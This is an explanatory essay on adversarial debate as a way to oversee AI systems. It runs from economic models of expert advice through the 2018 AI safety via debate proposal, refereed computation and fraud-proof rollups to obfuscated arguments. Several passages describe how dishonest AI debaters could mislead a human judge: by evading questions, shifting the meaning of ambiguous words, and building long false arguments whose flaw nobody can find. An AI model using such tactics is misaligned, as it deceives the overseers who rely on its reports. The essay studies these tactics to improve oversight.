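The father may have to rely on his daughters' word. In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan consider a decision-maker who consults two perfectly informed experts in turn and can't check what they tell him. If both experts are biased in the same direction, he gains nothing by hearing the second. If they are biased in opposite directions, hearing the second always helps. One statement from each still won't reveal everything, but full revelation becomes possible if they can also rebut each other.

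In practice, lying often has a downside for the liar, such as the time it takes to fabricate a document or the damage to their reputation. In *Competition in Signaling*, Vaccari (2022) studied two parties who both know exactly how much better one option is than the other. They want different options chosen, and each reports a figure for this difference to a judge, who then chooses. A party loses nothing by reporting the truth, and loses more the further its report is from the truth.

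Vaccari found equilibria in which the judge always chooses as if he knew everything, but considers them implausible. They depend on the judge's beliefs jumping abruptly when the reports change slightly, and they disappear if communication is even slightly noisy. In the equilibria Vaccari considers reasonable, both parties tell the truth if one option is far better, because a lie large enough to change the decision would do the party telling it more harm than good. When the options are closer, each party sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates. If their reports favour different options, the judge knows that at least one is false. If the parties also differ only in which option they prefer, he does best to follow the more extreme report.

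Shin suspected that his result depended on verifiable evidence, and Vaccari showed that it does. When parties can misreport at some loss to themselves, a judge may do better to investigate for himself. The proof assumes that the judge's own investigation is nearly always accurate, so it shows that investigating can be better than relying on the parties, but not how often it is. But Vaccari's model also assumes that the parties know everything and can't stay silent, and he notes that both assumptions favour the adversarial procedure.

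Allowing cross-examination to curb withholding and exaggeration does not always improve verdicts. In *Adversarial Persuasion with Cross-Examination*, Claude Fluet and Thomas Lanzi model two opposed parties who spend resources to gather evidence and can then withhold some of it. If the parties can question each other's reports, the judge is better able to tell when someone has withheld something. But the parties also gather less evidence, which can make verdicts worse. Each party gains less from evidence she can't use selectively, and she can attack her opponent's report instead of finding facts of her own. A court that allows cross-examination may therefore also need rules that make the parties search for evidence.

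### Debates made only of true statements

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) apply similar reasoning to the OpenAI researchers' 2018 proposal that two AI systems should argue before a human judge. In their simplest model, a *feature debate*, the world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The true answer to the question is also between 0 and 1 and depends on some of these features. Both debaters know the whole list. They choose their answers simultaneously, then take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed N.

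The judge knows how probable every possible world was at the start, and revises that correctly in the light of the features he has heard about. He then rewards the debaters according to how close their answers are to his final estimate:

reward of debater 1 = distance from the estimate to answer 2 − distance from the estimate to answer 1

Debater 2's payoff is the negative of this, so the debate is zero-sum. Kovařík and Carey leave out lies because the judge can check one feature per debate. If an opponent can point out a false statement and the judge can test and penalise it, a debater gains nothing by lying.

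Suppose the question is whether all 100 tiles on a roof are sound. The true answer is 1 if they are and 0 if any is cracked. The judge thinks each tile independently has a 99 per cent chance of being sound, and so puts the chance that they all are at about 37 per cent. Each debater may make two statements.

If tile 58 is cracked, the debate produces the correct answer. A debater who answered 0 can mention that tile, and the judge's estimate drops to 0. No true statement about the other tiles can raise the estimate again, so a debater who gave a higher answer will lose. Both debaters can foresee this, so they will answer 0.

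But if all 100 tiles are sound, the two debaters can reveal at most four, which raises the judge's estimate to only about 0.38, so a debater who truthfully answers 1 will lose to one who answers 0.38. The loser can't prevent this, and the opponent can even stall by using up statements on the colour of the gutters. Both debaters therefore do best to answer 0.37 or 0.38, which is wrong by more than 0.6, although neither has said anything false.

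Kovařík and Carey call a debate *truth promoting* if best play leads to the true answer in every possible world. The debate about the roof would be truth promoting if each debater could make 100 statements, because either of them could then describe every tile. A debate about any other question is also truth promoting if the answer depends on no more features than one debater may reveal.

The limit on statements can also hide the balance of evidence. If Ruth and Joan may each show their father only two of the ten documents, he will see two on each side. If they may each show five, Joan will run out after four and their father will learn that Ruth has more. A judge who wants to know which side has more support must let the arguers continue until one of them has nothing left to add.

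The judge in a feature debate considers the facts he hears but not why the debaters chose them, which is the mistake Yudkowsky described. If he asked why nobody had mentioned a cracked tile, he would realise that a debater who gave a low answer would have won easily by pointing one out, and he could conclude that all 100 tiles were sound. This works only if the debaters would have found any cracked tile. In the model they would, because they see the whole world, but real debaters may not have looked. Kovařík and Carey suggest debaters with imperfect information as one extension of the model.

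### Adversarial procedures in the laboratory

In one laboratory experiment, reported in *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking* (1972), John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind led some participants to expect that a defendant had acted unlawfully. The participants then judged a case presented by either two opposed advocates or one neutral person. The expectation influenced their verdicts less when they heard the two advocates. This is some support for the adversarial procedure, but the experimenters supplied the evidence, so the experiment didn't test whether opposed advocates would have found or disclosed more of it.

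Michael Block and colleagues examined disclosure more directly in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (2000). The inquisitorial procedure was better at bringing out a damaging fact known to one party when the opponent knew nothing about it, but the adversarial procedure was better when the opponent had some clue. Similarly, in the case of the plumber's report, Ruth could protect her father from a misleading silence only if she had a copy.

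Cheryl Boudreau and Mathew McCubbins's *Nothing But the Truth?* (2008) reports an experiment in which two experts with opposed interests advised jurors and were allowed to lie. The experts told the truth often enough to improve the jurors' decisions, although game theory predicted that the jurors would learn nothing useful from them. The experts were more truthful when they faced a penalty for lying or a threat of verification. People may therefore be more honest than the models assume, though a laboratory session gives them much less reason to deceive than a lawsuit does.

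*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that even when accurate statements lead a judge to the correct verdict, his other beliefs can still depend on which true things the debaters choose to tell him.

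## Narrowing a dispute until a judge can check one step

In Kovařík and Carey's debate about the roof, a truthful debater could not show that all 100 tiles were sound, because each statement described only one tile. She would do much better if she could claim that every tile was sound and challenge her opponent to name a cracked one. The judge would then need to check at most one tile. The same idea lets a weak judge settle much larger questions, as long as someone knows where the error is and can point to it.

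### A thousand receipts

Suppose Ruth has kept 1,024 receipts for work on the house and says they come to £61,900. Joan says the total is wrong. Their father can read a receipt and add two numbers, but he doesn't want to add up all 1,024 receipts.

He asks Ruth for the total of the first 512 receipts and the total of the last 512, and checks that her two figures add up to £61,900. If they do, but £61,900 is wrong, at least one of the two figures must be wrong, so he asks Joan which. Ruth then splits that half in two, and they repeat the process until one receipt is left. In the table, the receipts come to £61,400, and Ruth has recorded a £40 repair as £540.

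| Halving | Receipts in dispute | Ruth's total | Her figures for the two halves | Half that Joan rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 to 1,024 | £61,900 | £30,200 and £31,700 | Second |
| 2nd | 513 to 1,024 | £31,700 | £15,900 and £15,800 | Second |
| 3rd | 769 to 1,024 | £15,800 | £8,100 and £7,700 | First |
| ... | ... | ... | ... | ... |
| 10th | 777 and 778 | £610 | £540 and £70 | First |

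The father reads receipt 777, sees £40 instead of £540, and rejects Ruth's total. He has done ten additions and read one receipt. With a million receipts, he would need 20 additions and still read only one receipt.

Ruth could try to hide the extra £500 by spreading it over all the receipts, at about 49 pence each. Both halves would then be wrong at every stage, and the last figure still wouldn't match its receipt. But this exposes her only because receipts are exact. If the father could tell two amounts apart only when they differed by a pound or more, he would accept the last figure, and Ruth would get away with the £500.

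The father needs only one honest daughter, and he doesn't have to know which. If Ruth's total is false and Joan is honest, Joan always has a false figure to reject. If Ruth is honest, all her figures are true, so the last receipt will match her figure whichever halves Joan rejects. If neither is honest, Joan might deliberately reject a half that Ruth added correctly, and he would then accept a false total.

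Joan also has to know at every stage which half is wrong, so sincerity isn't enough. If she rejects a correct half, Ruth can tell the truth from then on and win. Suppose there is one wrong receipt and Joan knows only that the total is too high. If she guesses each time, she has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the wrong receipt. Even if she chooses correctly 90 per cent of the time, she will get all ten choices right only about 35 per cent of the time. To be sure of winning, she has to add up the receipts herself, so the procedure greatly reduces the father's work but not hers.

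Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025), in *Refereed Learning*, use almost exactly this procedure, which they call "certifiable sum", as part of a method for choosing the more accurate of two machine-learning models. The method is meant for cases where checking a single prediction is expensive. For example, to check a prediction about how proteins interact, a laboratory may have to make the proteins and photograph them with an electron microscope. If two competing experts help and one of them is honest, the person choosing between the models has to look up only one true answer.

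### A game for training AI systems

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems to play a game built on this idea. Two systems each answer a question. They may give the same answer, so neither has to defend something false. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the systems learn by playing against copies of themselves, as programs have learned to play Go.

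Their example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because she has given up her claim that Alaska is best.

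The arguments for and against Alaska and Bali form a tree, in which each point has several possible replies. A debate follows a single path through the tree, so the debaters never list every argument. A debater in this game needs to expose only one flaw, just as Joan needs to find only one wrong receipt, whereas a team in ordinary competitive debating loses credit for each argument it leaves unanswered.

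The proposal depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." This is clearly true with the receipts, because Ruth has to invent a new false figure at every stage, while Joan only has to point to it. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. If the claim holds, they hope that the best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, though training might not find it.

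The judge in a debate is like a beginner watching two strong players at Go. The beginner can't tell which of two moves is better, but he can see who wins the game, which is some evidence about the moves.

### "There is" and "for every"

To estimate how much such a game could achieve, Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or cube. They then asked which questions this judge could settle with different amounts of help.

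| Help the judge gets | When the answer is yes | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | The judge's own calculation gives yes | P |
| One statement | There is a statement that makes the judge say yes | NP |
| One statement and one reply | There is a statement such that, for every reply, the judge says yes | Second level of the "polynomial hierarchy" |
| A debate whose length may grow with the question | There is a statement such that, for every reply, there is a further statement such that, for every reply to that ... the judge says yes | PSPACE |

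The class P contains the problems that the judge can solve alone, such as adding up a list of receipts.

NP contains problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. Suppose the father wants to know whether any set of the receipts adds up to exactly £5,000. He might have to try a huge number of combinations, but if Ruth hands him the right receipts, he can add them up. But if no such set exists, a single statement from Ruth may not be enough to prove it.

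Letting an opponent reply helps the judge assess claims about every possible alternative. Alaska is the best holiday if the judge prefers it to every other place Bob could name. The judge doesn't need to think of the alternatives, because Bob has a motive to name the best one.

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Many board games belong to PSPACE if their length is limited. White can win if White has a move such that, whatever Black replies, White has another move, and so on until White wins. The receipts have the same structure. Ruth's total is right if she can split it into two half-totals such that, whichever half Joan rejects, Ruth can split that half into two quarter-totals, and so on until the last figure matches the receipt.

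A computer with limited memory can work out who wins a long debate by trying every line of play in turn. This may take an enormous time, but the computer can reuse the same memory for each line. Conversely, a debate can check a very long computation that used little memory. Alice states what the memory contained halfway through, Bob says which half of the run is wrong, and they keep halving the disputed part until they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

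Irving and colleagues conclude that for any problem in PSPACE, a debate before some polynomial-time judge leads to the right answer if both sides play their best. For example, suppose Alice claims to know exactly how many prime numbers have up to 300 digits. No computer could test every number in that range, but Bob could dispute her answer by repeatedly halving the range and picking a half where he thinks her count is wrong. After about 1,000 halvings, the judge would have to test only one number.

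Computer scientists had studied similar games long before this. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of all-powerful parties convincing a limited checker back to a 1981 paper on a type of computer that alternates between "there is" and "for every" steps.

Irving and colleagues describe the comparison with PSPACE as only an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to solve every problem in the class. The theorem shows that the judge's weakness need not be what limits the game.

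### What the 2018 argument assumes

The theorem assumes that both debaters play as well as possible. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to tell lies that he can't refute. Irving and colleagues would make the debaters equally skilled by using two copies of the same system.

Narrowing a dispute also assumes that the judge is right about the final step. A computer program can test whether a number is prime, but a human judge may reject a true statement because it conflicts with something she already believes. She may also have to judge steps that contain words she doesn't understand. In one example from Irving and colleagues, the debaters narrow a dispute about a proof of several thousand pages to four lines about "forgetful functors" and "left adjoints". If both debaters accept the first three lines, a judge who has never met these terms may be able to see that the fourth follows.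 The researchers expected this example to make readers uneasy and were unsure whether people are good at such checks.

The debaters must also be able to find the whole argument, including any flaw in it. The theorem ensures this by assuming they have unlimited computing power. Real debaters might know that an argument contains a mistake without knowing where it is, as with an *obfuscated argument*.

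Some false claims still have no single false step. Suppose Ruth says she rolled a fair die 1,000 times and got a six every time. A six is a plausible result for any one roll, so Joan can't win by narrowing the dispute to one of them. Irving and colleagues point out that the halving procedure fails in the same way for simulations that involve chance, because a liar can choose the "random" events to suit herself. Joan could object that 1,000 sixes are too many, but there may not always be such an obvious pattern.

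Arguments that combine many weak pieces of evidence cause a similar difficulty. One doubtful piece shouldn't defeat the whole argument, so the rule that one flaw is enough to lose would be unfair to an honest debater. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated that confidence.

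They tested the game on a small scale with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that could recognise a digit from six randomly chosen pixels 59.4 per cent of the time. Two players saw the whole image. One claimed the true digit, the other committed in advance to a false one, and they took turns revealing six pixels in total to the judge. The honest player beat all nine possible lies on 88.9 per cent of the images. When the liar didn't have to commit to a digit, the figure was 74.4 per cent. The players couldn't lie about the pixels, so the test was much easier for an honest player than a debate in words. Later experiments with texts had mixed results. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), short debates failed to help judges at first, but debate beat consultancy when the debaters could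 consult a text hidden from the judge.

### Computers that check each other's calculations

The method works best when every step is exact, as in a computer program. Suppose someone with a small computer pays several people to run a large program for her. If she takes their most common answer, she has to trust most of them. *Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013) shows how she can get the right answer if even one of them is honest.

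When two machines run the same program and give different answers, they started in the same state and ended in different ones, so there is a first step where their results differ. A binary search finds that step, and the client runs it herself to see which machine is wrong. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the program's length, so a program with a billion steps takes about 30 rounds. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum built a working version for Windows programs and tested it on commercial cloud servers.

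A dishonest machine might try to change its claims about its memory partway through the dispute. To prevent this, each machine sends a *hash* of its memory at the chosen points. A hash is a short fingerprint of data, and in practice nobody can find different data with the same fingerprint. The machine therefore can't alter the contents later, even though the client never has to receive them in full.

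*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to neural network training. The procedure finds the training step at which two machines diverged, then the first operation within that step that gave different results. The client has to repeat only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The whole procedure takes less than ten times as much computation as running the program, whereas a cryptographic proof that one machine ran it correctly takes at least 10,000 times as much.

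But the method fails if two honest machines can get different results. Computers round their numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and different chips use different orders. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote software that makes every chip use the same order, which made training and running a small Llama model about 60 per cent slower. They also note that the client will still accept a wrong answer if every machine is dishonest.

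Blockchains use the same kind of dispute procedure to protect large sums of money. A blockchain is a public record that many computers maintain together, which makes calculations on it expensive, so an *optimistic rollup* processes transactions elsewhere and posts only the results to the blockchain. A result stands unless somebody challenges it within a fixed period. *Optimistic and Validity Rollups* (2022) describes a system in which the two sides of a challenge repeatedly halve the disputed calculation, and either side loses if it stops responding. When they reach the first instruction they disagree about, the blockchain carries out that instruction itself.

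Arbitrum, a rollup on the Ethereum blockchain, has used one such procedure, called BoLD, since February 2025. According to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025), an attacker who got a false result confirmed might be able to steal about $10 billion. The honest side has a week to respond and needs to post at most about 60 messages.

One honest party is enough here too, but even when every step is exact, that party has to look for the error and be able to report it. *Shades of Finality and Layer 2 Scaling* (2022) points out that everyone can save effort by assuming that somebody else has checked the results, especially when cheating seems unlikely. An attacker may also try to keep the honest side's messages out of the record until time runs out.

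### Words that change their meaning

When people argue in words, the steps are much less exact. In late 2019, a team at OpenAI tested the 2018 proposal by having people debate tricky physics problems. One problem was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90 per cent of the time within ten minutes.

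Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020) report in *Writeup* that free-form debates didn't work reliably, even when clever and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them, and often steered the discussion away from the weak parts of their case. So the team introduced rules that made the debaters choose one *sub-claim* (a claim that forms part of a larger one) at a time and argue only about that.

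Another problem is that a debater can defend a false claim by changing what an ambiguous word means. Suppose Ruth says there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She splits her claim into three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If Joan rejects the second figure, Ruth says that "between" includes 5, so she means 5 and 7. If Joan instead objects that Ruth has counted 5 twice, Ruth says that "between" doesn't include 5. Each reply defends the part under attack but makes another part false, and a judge who looks at only one part may not notice.

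A single question would clear up this example, which is adapted from one by Barnes and colleagues. Their real debates were harder. In one, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from a floating iceberg, "its displacement increases", so the water spills over. Displacement is the volume of water that an object pushes aside. It increases only if "the iceberg" means the ice without the air, and that increase doesn't make the water spill over. The honest debater struggled to explain this because each argument was limited to 250 characters. The judge couldn't just penalise ambiguity either, because honest debaters are also ambiguous when they have so little space.

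The team's solution was *cross-examination*. A debater can question a copy of the opponent taken at the moment the opponent made a statement. The copy hasn't seen the rest of the debate, so it can't choose whichever meaning later turned out to be convenient. If several copies give the same answer, the honest debater knows which meaning to attack. If their answers differ, she can show the judge the contradiction. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the answers that a debater chooses to quote.

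Human debaters can't be copied in this way, as an AI system can, so Barnes and colleagues suggest going back and replaying the debate when an answer seems to have changed. Alternatively, each side could have a second member who leaves the room and later answers the question without knowing what has happened since.

Cross-examination also makes the game more powerful in theory. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about a long calculation, and the computer's memory at each stage is too large for the judge to read. Without cross-examination, Alice can only describe the memory vaguely, and she can interpret her description to fit whichever half of the calculation Bob attacks. With cross-examination, Bob can ask copies of Alice from earlier in the debate about individual bits of the memory. If they answer consistently, Alice is bound by those answers, much as a machine is bound by its hash. According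 to Barnes and colleagues, this raises the game's power from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are so long that even checking one may take exponential time.

The team found cross-examination promising in several practical cases but had not shown that it always works. A dishonest debater might give answers too vague to contradict anything. The case for cross-examination also depends on the honest debater being able to predict the opponent's answers, which is a reasonable assumption for copies of one AI system but not for two people. Cross-examination also doesn't help if an argument is so long that neither debater can find the mistake.

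### How little the judge has to read

In the receipts example, Joan needed ten turns to lead her father to the mistake, but she would need only one if Ruth wrote down the running total after every receipt. Joan would point to one line, and their father would check whether the previous total plus that receipt equals the new total. Ruth would have to write much more, but their father would have less to read.

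Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) use this idea in *Debate is efficient with your time* to work out how little a judge needs to read. They define the *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no question as the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to be sure of the right answer when one debater is honest. The debate can be any length.

Their main bound applies to any calculation that a computer can carry out with a circuit of simple *gates*, each of which combines two bits into one:

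bits the judge must read ≤ log₂(number of gates) + 3

Alice writes down the output of every gate in the circuit. If her final answer is wrong, at least one gate must have the wrong output for its inputs, and Bob points to one. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes log₂(number of gates) bits, and then its output and two inputs, which take three more. For a circuit with a million gates, that is about 23 bits.

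The judge can't do much better than this. After reading each bit, she can go to one of two places next, depending on its value, so if she reads only ten bits, there are at most about 1,000 places she might look. If the answer to a question depends on every one of a million bits, all of them must be places she might look, so she needs to read at least 20.

For harder problems, Alice and Bob can first hold a complete debate of the kind Irving and colleagues described in 2018. Alice then writes out every step a judge would take to decide who won, and Bob points to a faulty one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that this lets a judge settle any problem in PSPACE by reading a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. They say about 20 bits are enough for a question a million bits long, however complex the problem. That seems slightly too optimistic, because the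 bound also depends on how much work it takes to check the debate. If checking it took a trillion logic gates, the judge would have to read 43 bits, which is still very few.

The judge in the proof reads bits and applies a rule of logic to them, and the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the result doesn't mean that a person could supervise an AI system by answering 43 questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models need so little checking. They also leave open what happens when the debaters' computing power is limited or the final step calls for a human value judgement.

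### Simple falsehoods and long refutations

Public life seems to offer many counterexamples to the 2018 claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. In *Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate*, which summarises a conversation with John Wentworth, Eli Tyre observes that simple, attractive falsehoods often beat complicated truths on social media and in the press.

Tyre's example is the minimum wage. The simple argument for it is that many people work hard for very little, so the law should guarantee them fair pay. Tyre thinks this argument is wrong, but that explaining why would almost take a short textbook on supply and demand. Some economists would disagree with him, and he allows that there may be better arguments for the minimum wage, but simple, wrong arguments often do need long rebuttals. He adds that a longer explanation gives an opponent more to attack, so a debater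 who needs one to defend the truth may be at a systematic disadvantage.

One commenter replied that this is "a feature, not a bug". Every extra step could be mistaken, so long arguments deserve more suspicion. If each of ten steps has a 95 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60 per cent. This is a good reason to be careful with long arguments in general, but it doesn't help someone whose long argument is correct.

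A better answer, from Irving and colleagues, is that the judge doesn't have to read the textbook. Long arguments are usually long because they cover many points, and a debate explores only the one in dispute. Joan's full case against Ruth's total might run to 1,024 receipts, but she wins with ten short statements. If the opponent attacks one page of the textbook, the debaters need to discuss only that page. An attack on a sound page should fail when the judge looks closely.

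No rule forces people in a public discussion to narrow their dispute. A politician can change the subject when someone finds a flaw, and most of the audience never hears the reply. In a rule-bound debate, a debater who drops a claim loses, and the judge has to stay until the end. Tyre thinks that continually narrowing the argument might make debate better than public discussion at finding the truth. The OpenAI team's experience fits this explanation fairly well. Their free-form debates went wrong in much the way public arguments do, and they responded by adding stricter rules. But the new rules exposed the problem of ambiguity, so a few simple rules were evidently not enough.

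A little informal evidence suggests that lying is hard under suitable rules. Irving and colleagues built a website where two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and try to convince a judge, who can't see it, which animal it shows. Each may reveal one pixel. If Alice says that a spot is the cat's green eye, Bob might call it a blade of grass. Alice can then ask why there is no green just above or below it, and Bob has to invent another explanation. This continues until they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice can reveal. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, though they didn't run a formal experiment.

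The rules don't answer Tyre's other objection, which is that the judge may be biased. He compares debate to an efficient market in which people expect three times as much pleasure from a lollipop as they will get. Such a market supplies far too many lollipops. In the same way, skilled debaters will give a biased judge whatever arguments persuade her, even when those arguments lead her away from the truth. A dispute about the minimum wage, for example, might come down to whether one study of employment in one town was sound. Narrowing the dispute that far would greatly help a judge who can assess the study fairly, but a judge who badly wants the study to be wrong could still give the wrong verdict.

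## Flawed arguments whose flaw neither side can find

Joan could expose a false total only because she had added up the receipts herself and knew at every stage which half was wrong. With some arguments, nobody can find the error this way. Joan may have excellent reasons to think that Ruth's conclusion is false, and therefore that one of Ruth's steps is wrong, without knowing which one, and Ruth may not know either. An *obfuscated argument* is a long argument for a false conclusion in which neither side can find the faulty step in reasonable time.

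The OpenAI team ran into such arguments in its debates about physics. Barnes and Christiano (2020) report in *Debate update* that the stricter rules dealt with evasion and ambiguity. But they found that a dishonest debater could still often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find, and they had no fix for this.

### "One of your steps is wrong"

Suppose Alice says that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, is prime. Bob knows that it isn't, because he has run a *primality test*, a quick calculation that can show that a number has factors without finding them. He can also prove that the test is reliable. Alice defends her answer by choosing a number X and making two claims. The first is that no number from 2 to X divides RSA-2048, and the second is that no number between X and the square root of RSA-2048 divides it.

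If both claims were true, RSA-2048 would be prime. It is the product of two primes, and the smaller one lies in one of Alice's two ranges, so exactly one of her claims is false, but Bob can't tell which. If he could always tell, he could keep halving the range and find the factor in about 1,000 steps. Much of the world's encryption has relied on nobody being able to factor numbers like this one.

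Bob's best reply is that one of the two claims is wrong but he can't say which. This doesn't win the debate, because Alice can say the same about his proof that the primality test is reliable. The judge then has two complicated arguments, each attacked by someone who can't point to a mistake. If she accepts such attacks, any debater can defeat any long argument, including a sound one, but if she rejects them, Alice can give a false answer without being refuted.

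This slightly simplified example comes from Barnes and Christiano, who don't think it would fool a judge for long. Bob could explain that mathematicians are much better at finding mistakes in short proofs than at factoring enormous numbers. If Alice can't find a mistake in his proof, that is some evidence that there isn't one, but his failure to find the factor is no evidence that she is right. In the physics debates, the team could find no such difference between the honest and dishonest arguments.

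### Why equal skill is not enough

Alice doesn't need to know where her own mistake is. In a method Barnes and Christiano describe, she starts with the false conclusion she has to defend and picks a related statement, A, that seems about 50 per cent likely to be true. She then claims that A is true and that if A is true, so is her conclusion. Because the conclusion is false, exactly one of these two claims is false, but finding out which one requires settling whether A is true.

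She can split both claims again, choosing the new statements so that a true claim always splits into two true ones and a false claim splits into one true and one false. After ten rounds, she has 1,024 claims, only one of which is false. As far as either debater can tell, each claim is 99.9 per cent likely to be true.

Alice built this argument just by thinking of statements that neither debater could settle, but Bob would have to settle ten of them to refute it. The 2018 proposal makes the debaters equally skilled by using two copies of one system, so Bob knows whatever Alice knows. That doesn't help here, because Alice doesn't know where the mistake is either.

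A truthful arguer can also produce an obfuscated argument by accident. A programmer may write one enormous function, believe it works, and know no better than her reviewer where the bugs are. Mathematicians have sometimes believed wrong proofs for years.

The OpenAI team constructed obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions it was studying, including ones about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. The honest arguments were also long. Two of them already had about 30 statements each when the team had written out less than half. The debaters' largest disagreement about any final statement was between almost 100 per cent and 96 per cent confidence, and a judge would often have had to be at least 99 per cent sure to side with the honest debater.

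An honest expert may sense that an argument is flawed and still be unable to convince the judge. Her suspicion may come from having solved hundreds of similar problems, and she may not be able to explain it step by step.

The evidence for this is fairly thin. The team hadn't systematically tested whether other physicists could find the flaws in the arguments, and it isn't clear how common the problem is outside physics. In a discussion in 2025, Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers behind the 2018 proposal, said that later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem.

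### Checking a few steps at random

If nobody knows where to look, the judge could check some steps at random. Whether this works depends on how many steps are wrong. The table is for an argument with 1,000 steps.

| Faulty steps | Chance that ten random checks find one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 65% |
| 250 | 94% |

If only one step is faulty, the judge has to check 500 steps to have an even chance of finding it. She also learns very little from a few checks that find nothing. If she starts out thinking the argument is equally likely to be sound or to have one faulty step, ten checks that find nothing will raise her confidence that it is sound from 50 per cent to about 50.3.

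So a judge can rely on random checks if the argument is short, or if it can be wrong only when many of its steps are wrong. Barnes and Christiano came to the same conclusion, and worried that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument. *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* (Buhl and colleagues, 2025) lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things developers would need before relying on debate to train very capable AI systems.

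### Writing out the whole argument

Alice could hide her mistake about RSA-2048 because she never had to spell out why no number up to X divides it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposes a protocol that requires her to spell out such reasoning. The simplest version extends the method of writing down a running total after every receipt. Alice carries out the entire task and writes down every step, with whatever a person would need to check it. Bob either accepts her work or points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step to decide who wins.

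An honest debater can always win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. She needs only slightly more computation than the task itself takes, and the amount of human judgement needed doesn't grow with the length of the argument. To defend her answer about RSA-2048, Alice would now have to write out a division for every number in both ranges, which no computer could finish.

Steps that depend on human judgement are harder, because people don't always agree. In the paper's example, Alice reviews the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to exclude any study with a clear methodological flaw. For each study, she states the probability that a person would call it flawed, say 75 per cent. She and Bob then each contribute a random number to a draw that marks the study as flawed with that probability, so neither can control the result. If Bob thinks 75 per cent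 is wrong, he stops the debate, and the judge asks a sample of people about that study. Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 75 per cent.

Small errors in many such estimates could add up to a wrong conclusion. The researchers therefore assume that if people's probabilities shifted by one percentage point, the probability of reaching a given conclusion would shift by at most K points. The number of opinions needed is proportional to K² and doesn't depend on the length of the review. Even when K is 1, the published protocol must measure people's opinions to within about 0.17 percentage points, which takes about 20 million answers about the disputed step. A practical version would presumably use a much rougher estimate. If K is large, because the conclusion depends on tiny differences, the protocol may save nothing.

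The main limitation is that somebody has to be able to write out the whole argument. For a large piece of software, Alice would have to explain how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. A powerful AI system might also reach a correct answer by reasoning that is too long for any computer to write out in full. Barnes and Christiano had noticed that if the debaters can write everything down, a model that imitates a human checker could read it all. Debate would still save human effort, since a person needs to look at only one step, but it would no longer let the judge explore a huge argument that nobody writes out.

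### Putting a probability on every step

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), the debaters can again leave most of the argument unwritten. Bob now only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true, rather than find the mistake, and Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob says how likely he thinks each answer is. Alice gets a small payment that is larger, on average, the more Bob agrees with her.
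2. Alice bets on whether the probability Bob has given the current claim is too high or too low. She then breaks the claim into a few sub-claims.
3. Bob gives each sub-claim a probability. He can also say how they are related, for example that exactly one of them is false.
4. A fixed rule works out what Bob's new probabilities imply about the current claim. Alice wins or loses her bet according to how far this differs from the probability he gave the claim before.
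5. Alice picks a sub-claim, which becomes the new claim, and they go back to step 2.
6. After an agreed number of rounds, the judge decides whether the last claim is true, and this settles Alice's final bet.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten sub-claims, of which exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob says that each is 90 per cent likely to be true and that exactly one is false, which fits his view that the whole claim is false. Alice now needs a sub-claim for which 90 per cent is too high or too low, and has to know which. If she picks one at random and bets that 90 per cent is too low, she gains 10 points nine times out of ten and loses 90 points the other time. On average she gains nothing:

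0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0

The protocol lets Bob say "one of your steps is wrong, but I don't know which" without losing as a result.

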